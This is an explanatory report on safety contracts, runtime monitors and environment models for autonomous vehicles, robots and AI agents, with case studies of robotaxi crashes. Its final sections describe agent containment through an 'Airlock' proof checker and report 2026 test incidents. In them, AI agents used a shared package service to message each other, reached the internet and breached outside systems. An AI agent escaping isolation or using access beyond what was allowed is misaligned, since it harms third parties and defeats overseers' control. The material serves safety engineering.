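The monitor could use only information available in operation, which ruled out the aircraft's exact position, even though a simulator can provide it. Torfah and colleagues also advise against using the camera images or the network's own estimates, since the monitor has to check these. Even a coarse division of the remaining conditions gives 6,144 combinations, and the data are noisy, so they learned approximate decision trees instead of searching for an exact rule. They weighted the training toward false alarms, which reduced the number of dangerous situations the monitor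 missed.

The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mostly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. These alarms revealed a real restriction on the operating domain that nobody had specified. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markings, where black skid marks covered the centerline.

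The first monitor could not have learned this, because skid marks were not among its inputs. Torfah and colleagues noticed the pattern and added skid marks to the inputs of a second monitor. This monitor raised an alarm after ten time steps over skid marks and switched to a safe controller, which steered the aircraft back to the center. Once the aircraft had passed the marks, the monitor switched back to the network.

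The simulations found the afternoon problem automatically, but a person had to add the variable that explained the rest. The switch to the safe controller came early enough in the experiment, but that controller was a simple stand-in for a human pilot, and the result may not hold for a pilot who has to look up and take hold of the controls. Any statistical guarantee for a learned monitor depends on how well the simulated conditions match those at real airports.

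### Recovering from a broken assumption

A monitor that can only stop the system interrupts its work whenever something unexpected happens. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) presents a method that lets a robot revise its assumptions and continue. A synthesis program constructs the robot's plan from a specification in the GR(1) format. Recovery has three steps.

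1. At each step of the plan, a monitor compares the situation before and after with every assumption about what the environment must never do.
2. If the environment has broken an assumption ψ, the program replaces it with "ψ or the change just observed" and looks for a new plan.
3. If no plan exists, the program searches for new skills, such as another route, that would make the task possible again.

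The researchers tested this on a mobile robot that carried a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The assumptions were that two obstacles, a stone and a cone, would stay in place, and that the cup would be filled or emptied only at the proper table. During one run, they broke these assumptions three times.

| What happened | Relaxing the assumption | Finding new skills | Making a new plan |
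|---|---|---|---|
| Stone moved to where the robot meant to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| Cup became empty on the way to the assembly table | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Cone moved into the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot recovered each time. It put the block where the stone had been, took the empty cup back to the loading table, and drove around the cone. According to Meng and Kress-Gazit, an earlier method would have prompted the user for an extra assumption here, such as that the obstacle repeatedly moves out of the way.

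The recoveries took from about 12.5 to about 98 seconds in total, which is acceptable for a robot that can stand still while it calculates. A car moving at 20 m/s would travel 250 meters during the shortest recovery and almost 2 kilometers during the longest. On a highway, a car would need a prepared response first and could begin this kind of recovery once it had stopped.

The relaxation is also very narrow. If an obstacle that should have stayed still moves, the relaxed assumption permits only the exact change observed, with everything else in the same place. If the stone moves again from its new position, it violates the assumption again. Keeping the assumption this strong makes a plan more likely to exist, but the robot learns only about that particular move and does not learn that people move stones.

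New skills cannot undo some violations. For example, if an obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is already there, the robot has broken its own safety requirement. New skills also do not help if the robot's low-level controllers do not carry them out reliably.

### Quantities that no sensor measures

The two-car examples depend on the follower's reaction time, which no sensor on the ego vehicle measures. If the driver behind is looking at a phone, the ego vehicle can detect the slower reaction only after it brakes, when it is too late to use that information.

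Engineers can instead monitor a quantity that the car measures, much as Seshia derives assumptions from sensor readings. If both cars travel at 15 m/s and must stay 2 meters apart for reaction times of up to 2.5 seconds, the earlier stopping calculation requires a gap of about 28 meters. A rear-facing radar can check this gap, and the car can slow down gradually when it is smaller. The monitor cannot check the remaining assumption, that no driver takes longer than 2.5 seconds to react. But this assumption is about drivers in general rather than one particular driver, so engineers can at least compare it with recorded traffic.

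Similarly, a car can estimate grip from how its wheels respond to braking, but that estimate describes the road under the car, not the bend ahead.

### Detection that comes too late

Even a measurable condition takes time to confirm. Suppose the domain requires visibility of at least 50 meters and the car travels at 20 m/s. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop in 43.3 meters, which is within the distance it can see. It then enters a fog bank where visibility is 30 meters and a truck is standing 60 meters in. To avoid false alarms, the car's monitor must detect fog for two seconds before it reports that the car has left its domain.

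| Time since entering the fog | Distance into the fog | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 30 m | The truck becomes visible |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | The car starts braking for the truck, and the monitor reports the fog |
| 3.2 s | 60 m | The car hits the truck at about 12.6 m/s |

The monitor works as specified but makes no difference, because its report arrives just as the car is braking anyway. An instant report followed by full braking would have stopped the car after 43.3 meters, almost 17 meters short of the truck. But a monitor that reports instantly will also make the car brake hard for a puff of exhaust.

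Even without the truck, if the monitor takes two seconds, the car spends 84 meters above the speed limit in its proof. With 30 meters of visibility, that limit is about 16.2 m/s, the fastest the car can go and still stop for what it sees. The car travels 50 meters before it responds to the monitor's report and another 34 while it slows gently at 2 m/s². To slow down in time, it has to detect the fog at least 84 meters before reaching it, so the monitor needs a forecast of conditions ahead, like the prediction that Torfah and colleagues built into their labels.

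A human who has to take over needs even more time. Under J3016, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. If the person takes five seconds to respond and the car is traveling at 20 m/s, the system has to drive safely for another 100 meters.

### The fallback maneuver has a contract too

SAE International uses "fallback" for the response to a system failure or to leaving the operating domain. Either a person takes over or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, for example by switching on its hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder and parking. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) says that identifying and verifying the correct fallback is "non-trivial", and that engineers have fewer tools for specifying reasonable behavior when the system can no longer achieve the desired behavior.

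The maneuver can be written as a contract (A_F, G_F). For pulling over, the guarantee G_F might be "the car stands on the shoulder within 30 seconds without hitting anyone". The assumption A_F would include a free shoulder, working brakes and steering, sensors that can see the shoulder, and drivers behind who respond to a slowing car. If R is the set of all situations in which the monitor may start the maneuver, the engineers have to show that

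R ⊆ A_F.

This is hard because the maneuver starts when something has already gone wrong. If heavy rain blocks the cameras' view, for example, it triggers the fallback and also keeps the car from seeing the shoulder. SAE International also allows a vehicle to operate temporarily outside its domain during a fallback, so A_F has to cover conditions in which nobody has proved normal driving safe. It helps that the maneuver can be much simpler than normal driving, since the car may limit its speed and steering and only has to reach the side of the road.

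SAE International recognizes that some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves only if there is a clear shoulder. They do not qualify as Level 4, because they cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition everywhere in their operating domain.

On a road without a shoulder, the car can stop in its lane, but other drivers must then avoid it. In the fog from the earlier example, a driver approaching at 20 m/s sees the stopped car 30 meters ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver covers all 30 meters before braking and hits the car at full speed, so the stopped car now poses the same hazard as the truck in that example. People closer to the car may also be at risk. A car that pulls over after a collision can injure someone it no longer detects, as has happened on a public road.

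Engineers can add a second fallback for cases where A_F is false, but that fallback also has assumptions. They can also restrict the domain to roads where the first fallback always works, as the University of York recommends when developers cannot otherwise show that the system is safe enough. On a 600-meter bridge without a shoulder, a car at 20 m/s has nowhere to pull over for 30 seconds. It should enter only if it can predict that visibility, rain and its own sensors will stay within limits until it reaches the other side. If it cannot predict this, the domain has to exclude the bridge and every trip that crosses it.

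## Automated-vehicle crashes traced to gaps in models of road users

Crashes on public roads suggest which assumptions engineers miss in practice. In six cases between 2016 and 2026, driving software misjudged another road user or the consequences of its own response. These cases show what an environment model would have had to contain, but not whether a proof would have failed, because as far as is publicly known, none of the companies built their software on a full set of formal contracts.

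The official records vary in authority. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently and determines a probable cause. Manufacturers write the recall reports that the road-safety regulator NHTSA publishes on its website, so the causes they give are the companies' own accounts.

The gaps fall into four kinds, and some cases involve more than one:

- The model leaves out a road user or a behavior.
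- The model includes the road user but predicts its behavior wrongly.
- A perception fault keeps the car from applying the model to what is actually there.
- A fallback action depends on an assumption that nobody stated.

### Wrongly predicted vehicles

In February 2016, a Lexus running Google's self-driving software was about to turn right in Mountain View, California, when it detected sandbags around a storm drain. To get past them, it had to move left within a wide lane. DW reports that it did so at 2 mph and struck the side of a bus traveling straight ahead at 15 mph (6.7 m/s). Nobody reported injuries. Both the software and the test driver had predicted that the bus would yield. IndustryWeek's *Google Racks Up Its First Self-Driving Accident* quotes a monthly report in which Google wrote that the bus driver probably assumed the car would stay put.

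Each driver relied on the other to give way, like the two cars in neighboring lanes whose contracts depend on each other. A worst-case model that let the bus keep its speed would have exposed the hazard. It could also have shown when a bus can yield. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s² to protect standing passengers, a bus at 6.7 m/s needs 25 meters to stop, so a closer bus cannot stop in time even if its driver intends to yield.

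Google changed the software so that its cars were less likely to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield. The cars could still expect them to yield, which is understandable, because a car that never expected other vehicles to yield could be stuck behind the sandbags for a long time. The explanation is Google's own, and the company accepted "some responsibility", according to Inquirer Technology's *Google self-driving car collides with bus*.

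On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit an articulated bus in San Francisco that had slowed while leaving a stop. According to the recall filing, which InsideEVs quotes, the software could mispredict a bus's movement when the rear section completely hid the front section and the bus then slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. The software could treat the hidden front section as still moving forward and predict that the rear section would move with it.

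Suppose the bus is traveling at 8 m/s when its front disappears from view, and it then brakes at 2 m/s². After three seconds of braking, it has traveled 15 meters instead of the 24 it would have covered at constant speed. A car that relies on the constant-speed prediction therefore has 9 meters less room than it calculated.

A simulation that represents the bus as one rigid box cannot produce this error. The environment model needs to give the bus two hinged sections, and the sensor model has to let one hide the other. A falsification tool could then plausibly have found the crash by varying when the bus brakes, without anyone thinking of that moment in advance. A much simpler rule, that the car keep a safe following distance from the rear section it can see, would also have helped. Associated Press' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023) reports that nobody was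 hurt and that Cruise updated the software two days after the crash. The explanation of the cause comes from Cruise, which also gave it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023).

Two cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the first collision, in which a Waymo car touched the pickup as a tow truck pulled it backwards, angled across a center turn lane and a traffic lane. According to Future Transport-News, the tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Neither collision caused injuries. Waymo (2024) attributed its cars' wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

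The direction a vehicle faces is usually a good clue to where it will go. But if a vehicle is towed at 10 m/s while angled 20 degrees from its direction of travel, a predictor that projects its motion along its own axis will place it nearly 7 meters too far to one side after two seconds, almost two lane widths. The second collision also shows that cars running the same software have the same gaps, so adding more of them provides no independent protection.

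Scenic's default cars face the direction of traffic, so an engineer would have had to add a vehicle that moves in a direction it does not face. The reachable sets used with adversarial models would have covered the towed pickup even if no one had thought of tow trucks, because a vehicle moving at a steady velocity stays in the middle of the set.

A worst-case model also allows the behavior of the two buses, one of which continued straight ahead while the other slowed down. The predictors in these cases excluded what happened. Waymo updated its fleet between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024, and then filed a recall for 444 units (NHTSA, 2024).

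### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The official report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timeline below combines summaries of its findings from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

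| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg but does not predict that she will cross |
| 1.5 s | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to swerve around what it takes to be a stationary obstacle |
| Milliseconds later | The system identifies a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandons the plan |
| 1.2 s | The system recognizes an emergency while the car is traveling at 40 mph |
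| 0.2 s | The system alerts the human operator that the car is slowing down |

At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 36 meters, the distance it covers in two seconds at that speed. The system therefore detected her early enough to stop. By the time it identified an emergency, the car was about 21 meters from her and could not have stopped in time even by braking fully at once.

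One gap was that the system did not expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Streetsblog reports that the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet (110 meters) away and that pedestrians had crossed at this spot before. If Uber's engineers had been required to write down "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" as an assumption, somebody would probably have objected. Benveniste and colleagues expect this kind of benefit from contracts.

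Correcting the assumption about where pedestrians can cross would not have been enough. The system kept changing the label it gave Herzberg, and each change reset her tracking history, so it did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path. Suppose a tracker needs one second of positions to estimate speed, but the label changes every 0.8 seconds. The tracker never produces an estimate, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s appears to be standing still. A proof that let pedestrians cross anywhere but assumed stable labels would have passed without covering this situation. The model also needed to allow the sensor system's labels to change at any time.

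The model of the human operator also mattered. Uber had disabled the driving system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the operator had to handle emergencies. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). However, even an attentive operator who takes 1.5 seconds to react cannot use a warning that comes 0.2 seconds before impact. A model of the operator that included only this reaction time would have shown that she had to notice the danger without help from the car.

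Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash, so this claim is little evidence of how the software would handle a different unusual crossing. Fortune also reports that the test unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash. STPA would include these decisions in the control structure, but a model of road users would not.

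### A pullover with a person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the robotaxi could not stop in time and also hit her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her forward, and stopped on top of her. TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* (2023) gives the distance as 20 feet (6 meters).

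Pulling over is a standard fallback, and it usually makes sense after a minor collision because it clears the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise blamed its collision-detection subsystem. An NHTSA summary quotes Cruise's explanation that the subsystem could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary", for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. NHTSA had opened an investigation of Cruise before the recall, but this account of the cause comes from the company.

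The contract for the pullover maneuver needed to assume that nobody was under the car, which an engineer could easily leave out. This assumption did not always hold, because a collision that left a person under the car could also trigger the maneuver.

Many simulations, including those in adaptive stress testing, end at the first collision, so they would not have reached the pullover. A model could expose the hazard only if it continued after the impact and included a person who could be lying on the ground out of the sensors' view. The guarantee also had to cover injuries during the fallback.

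A collision that is rare per mile may still be frequent enough across a large fleet to plan for. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Mammoth Times' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. NHTSA (2025) put the distance covered by Waymo's fleet at about two million miles a week. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet of that size would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

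California withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide. According to NHTSA (2023), Cruise updated its supervised test cars and committed to repairing the driverless ones before they returned to service.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses comes closest to the emergent hazards that systems theorists describe. Drivers in Texas and elsewhere in the US must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how its cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

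Waymo's software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. This version sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo says the behavior appeared only with this release.

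This resembles Rushby's three-component pattern, since stopping for the bus and clearing the way for it had worked together until the new predictor was added. The prediction also seems to have been wrong, because no one needs to clear the way for a bus that is letting children on or off.

Engineers could have found the conflict without knowing anything about the new predictor. A car that has stopped where it blocks a school bus cannot satisfy both "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" and "never block a priority vehicle", so the joint contract is unrealizable. Engineers could also leave the predictor as an undefined function, as Rushby does with the processors in the self-checking pair. The search can then try the case in which the predictor reports that the bus driver wants to move while the stop arm is still out. Both methods require an engineer to model the school bus as something to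 stop for and something to make way for.

Waymo's fix prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the way. The company noticed the first known event through its own monitoring on September 22 and installed the fix between November 5 and 17. In December, it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

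Other incidents had different causes. In the one that prompted NHTSA's investigation, a Waymo car approached a bus from a side street and drove around its front. Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* If so, the model of the bus may have been correct, but the car's sensors could not detect whether the bus's signals were active. The environment model would have needed to include a bus whose active signals are out of view, and the car would have needed a rule for what to do when it cannot determine whether the signals are active.

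The control structure, which includes remote assistants, was also involved. On January 12, 2026, after the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this account but no probable cause. Five other cars also passed the bus.

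If engineers model a remote operator as someone who may give any answer at any time, this incident is an immediate counterexample. They could then require a second opinion, or have the car wait until it has independently confirmed that the bus's stop arm is retracted. Waiting would cause little delay, because a school bus usually moves on within a few minutes.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Its explanation of the conflict between features may be correct but probably does not account for most of the incidents.

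### Closed lanes and police officers

After Waymo expanded to freeways, some of its robotaxis entered construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The first explanation is another conflict between requirements, and the second is a perception fault.

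More cars entered closed lanes that autumn. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country, in effect removing them from its operating domain for the time being. The company filed a new recall on November 19 and was still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

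One Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the maneuver confused him when he first encountered it in California. A model that lets every vehicle change lanes would have included the police cars' movements. But if the guarantee is only "no collision", a car that passes without touching anything satisfies it, even if it is heading toward people clearing debris from the road. The contract lacks a requirement not to pass, which Rushby would call an unanticipated requirement.

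Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, based on Waymo's filing, says the car stopped when an officer told it to. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

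In the Cruise bus crash, the software wrongly assumed that something it could no longer see was still moving. Here the Waymo car acted as if an officer's instruction had lapsed because it could no longer see the officer. An environment model could represent the officer as a component with memory, whose "stop" remains in force until the officer waves the car on. Waymo completed a software update to address this problem on November 6.

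A collision does not always mean that the model left out a road user or predicted one's behavior wrongly. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out between queued cars near a school. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car was traveling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and braked before the impact, and the child reported minor injuries. With a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², a car at that speed needs 8.6 meters to stop. To stop for a child who appears 5 meters ahead, it could be going no faster than about 12 mph. An engineer who may well have modeled children hidden behind cars would still have to decide how slowly the car should pass every queue. The NTSB's investigation was still open in March 2026.

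### Judging the models after the crash

After a crash, it is easy to identify what the model of road users left out, but engineers building the model face thousands of details they could include and do not know which will matter. It is fairer to ask what they could reasonably have known at the time.

By that standard, Uber's failure to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks deserves the strongest criticism. Buses that do not yield and school buses with their arms out are also ordinary, although the conflict between the software's features was less obvious. A pickup towed backwards at an angle is unusual. Few people would have listed an articulated bus that hides its own front and then brakes, so a search was a more realistic way to find that case. Cruise's case is mixed, because other drivers rarely throw a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, but it is not unusual for a pedestrian to be on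 the ground after a collision.

Engineers could try to avoid relying on hindsight by writing general rules that do not refer to particular crashes. The rules would be that other vehicles may brake or keep going regardless of what the automated car predicts, labels may be wrong, signals may be out of view, human helpers may make mistakes, and simulations continue after an impact. Together with guarantees that cover the relevant injuries and traffic laws, these rules would have exposed the hazard in all six main cases. But the right rules are easier to choose once the crashes are known, and a car that had to be safe under all the rules at once would often not move.

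The sample is also biased because it includes only cases that somebody traced to a gap in a model. No public count exists of the hazards developers found in simulation and removed before release, so the cases do not show how often modeling succeeds. Companies may also prefer to describe a defect as something their latest update fixes.

The gaps also do not measure overall safety, because a fleet can have a good record and still repeat a particular error. Waymo says its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that independent analyses support its claim to be safer than human drivers.

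| Case | Kind of gap | What the model needed | Source of the stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and a city bus, 2016 | Wrong prediction | A bus that may keep going | Company |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Missing behavior; perception fault | Crossings anywhere, changing labels, an operator who needs time to react | NTSB findings |
| Cruise and an articulated bus, March 2023 | Wrong prediction | Two hinged sections, one of which can hide the other | Company |
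| Cruise and a pedestrian, October 2023 | Unstated fallback assumption | A person under the car, and events after the first impact | Company |
| Waymo and a towed pickup, December 2023 | Wrong prediction | A vehicle that does not move the way it faces | Company |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026 | Wrong prediction; perception fault; missing operator behavior | A bus that cars must both stop for and make way for, signals out of view, an assistant who may be wrong | Company for the recall; preliminary NTSB facts for January 2026; NHTSA inquiry opened November 2026 |

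## Contracts for AI agents that act on computer systems

Companies also use language models to run software agents that book travel, make payments or write code by calling tools such as a mailbox or a payment service. Such an agent's environment consists of tools, accounts, networks and other agents. Because people designed most of this environment, it seems easier to model than a street, where pedestrians' behavior has no specification. A payment service, for example, accepts a payee and a spending limit and returns one of a few documented responses.

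An AI agent that acts on computer systems works in an open environment, which can change through events the agent doesn't control. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a small investment portfolio. While the agent works, messages arrive, prices move, other programs update the database it reads, and the broker executes earlier orders. A stranger can also email instructions meant to redirect the agent.

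### A proof for every call

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a contract that limits an agent's actions without relying on its training or intentions. The parties agree on a condition C that must hold at every moment. To use any tool, the agent must give a program called the Airlock a proof that the call keeps C true, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. Under C, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A language model produces the ratings using a prompt that both sides have approved. The Airlock also holds 300 euros for the agency. It releases the money when the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, and refunds it if the consulate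 refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

| The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the agency's partner hotel, which has no rating | Rejected |
| Book a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Rejected |
| Collect the 300 euros while the visa is still pending | Rejected |

The Airlock rejects these calls because no valid proof exists for them. It does not detect that the partner hotel pays the agency a commission or that the email is an attack.

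Each tool has a model of every state the system could be in during a call, including changes that other people or services cause. For every state that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the proof must show two things:

- The model covers the call, meaning that it allows at least one state.
- Every state that the model allows during the call satisfies C.

The first condition rules out the case Westman and Nyberg describe, in which a guarantee holds trivially because no behavior fits the models. The second resembles M || E ⊆ G for a single call. The Airlock may take control steps while the agent is still working on the proof, so the proof must also allow for a stated number of them.

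Proofs for individual calls let an agent use the budget more freely than a fixed rule does. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros keeps the total for three nights below 2,000, but it forbids one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which the proofs would allow because the three nights cost only 1,900 together.

The Airlock also has to keep C true between calls. Suppose an agent may spend 100 euros on cloud computing, its jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. If the Airlock waits a minute between checks, it has to start stopping the jobs once the bill exceeds

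100 − 2 × (1 + 5) = 88 euros.

Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties no longer have to work out in advance which actions are dangerous, and compare this to driving, where a crash is obviously unsafe but it is much harder to identify every situation in which braking or steering causes one. This reduces how much people have to foresee, but they still have to state which outcomes are unsafe and what each tool can do. An interaction they overlook would be missing from one of those two lists.

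### The record and the world

C is a condition on recorded information, such as a ledger of payments, whereas the family cares about the money that actually leaves its account. Even if the tool models include everything the tools really do, compliance with C protects the family only under two further conditions:

- Fidelity: the record remains a correct description of the world.
- Adequacy: whenever a record that satisfies C describes the world correctly, the world is safe.

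Ciliberto and colleagues show how a payment tool can meet both. For each payment j, let r be the amount reserved in the ledger, u the spending limit that the payment provider has issued, and a the amount charged so far. Fidelity means that

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ.

If the reservations add up to at most 2,000 euros, so do the charges.

The Airlock has to record each reservation before it requests the limit from the provider. Suppose the agent authorizes 900 euros and the hotel has not charged it yet. If the ledger counted only receipts, it would show zero, and the agent could authorize another 1,200 euros, for a possible total of 2,100. With the 900 euros already reserved, no valid proof exists for the second payment. The reservations also cover charges that arrive after the contract ends.

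The inequality u ≤ r depends on the Airlock's code, which engineers can verify, and on nobody else being able to issue payments. The inequality a ≤ u depends on the provider. If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 5 percent, the ledger has to reserve 945 euros for a 900-euro payment.

A contract can be inadequate even if the record is perfect. For example, it might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match. The agent could then prove every call correct and still book a useless trip. Rushby would call the missing date rule an unanticipated requirement.

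Ciliberto and colleagues also assume isolation, meaning that the agent can affect the world, the record and running tools only through calls that the Airlock has approved. An agent that could also issue payments directly might spend money that the ledger does not show. Engineers could widen the tool models to include everything such an agent might do, but they might then be unable to prove any call safe. Isolation lets them study the tools without the agent, and the results hold for every agent, including a malicious one.

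### Combining the assumptions

Proving all this again for every contract would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues package tools into capability modules. A payment module, for example, contains the payment tool, its model, the relation between the ledger and the world, and proofs that hold under stated conditions. It also describes what can change while nobody is using the module, such as a merchant charging an earlier payment.

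Engineers can combine a payment module with a booking module and reuse both sets of proofs if running either one causes no change in the other beyond what that module's description allows. Checking this should reveal interactions between services, but the engineers have to know that the services affect each other. If two modules draw on the same bank account and nobody has noticed, the check could pass even though one module affects the other.

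Adequacy still depends on the whole contract. Two payment providers might each stay below 1,200 euros but together exceed a budget of 2,000 euros, so the contract has to limit their combined total.

The remaining assumptions form a tree, in which each claim rests on more specific ones. For each claim, the parties record whether they have a proof, someone has taken responsibility for it, tests or monitoring reduce the risk, or they accept the risk. The Airlock's operator might take responsibility for isolation, the payment provider for its limits, and the hotel for keeping the room. If the provider later changes its access rules, the parties can see which proofs to review.

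Ciliberto and colleagues formalized the framework in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but report no measurements of how it performs in use. It is therefore unknown how often agents would find the proofs in time, what resources this would take, or how often people would write contracts that fail to capture what they want. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves several agents sharing resources to a second paper.

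### Tests that were meant to be isolated

In 2026, isolation failed while OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing how well their models could break into computer systems. In both cases, agents reached real systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first case. In July, agents gained access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, separate from each other. But they could install software packages from an internal service that many agents shared and that had its own internet access. The agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

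Parts of this were ordinary component failures, because the agents exploited security flaws. The messages are closer to an emergent hazard, since any storage that several agents can read and write can also carry messages between them. In Rushby's terms, the service was an unforeseen pathway of the kind that partitioning is meant to block.

An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the messages were. Staff closed a known route and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. Testing then resumed, and by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again. As with the self-checking pair, people had to generalize from a counterexample to the assumption behind it, but here they fixed only the particular case.

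Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found its agents' involvement only after an alert about unusual use of credentials on July 19.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorized access to systems at three organizations. The test environment involved an outside partner and, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests*, was connected to the internet by mistake. Nolan (2026) instead writes in Fortune that the models "broke out" of it. If Tolomia is right, the assumption of isolation was false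 before the agents did anything. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that the models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic identified them all within about a day of starting its review on July 23. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. A spot check of 300 random runs would have had about a 99 percent chance of missing all six.

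A proof-carrying contract assumes isolation, so it would have guaranteed nothing in either case. It might have helped earlier, because somebody has to supply evidence of isolation, which Ciliberto and colleagues define as explicitly ruling out influence through files, network connections and messages to other programs. An engineer who had to confirm that agents could not affect each other through shared files would probably have thought of the package service.

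### Agents that search for openings

Engineers can enforce a test's isolation as well as assume it, because an AI company can disconnect the test from the internet. A robotaxi company, by comparison, cannot remove pedestrians from a city. Isolation is also easier to monitor than another driver's reaction time, because an assumption monitor could raise an alarm at the first outside connection.

Useful agents need some outside connections. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, and Ciliberto and colleagues' sandbox may keep a connection to the company that runs the agent's language model. Each connection needs its own assumption about what else can pass through it.

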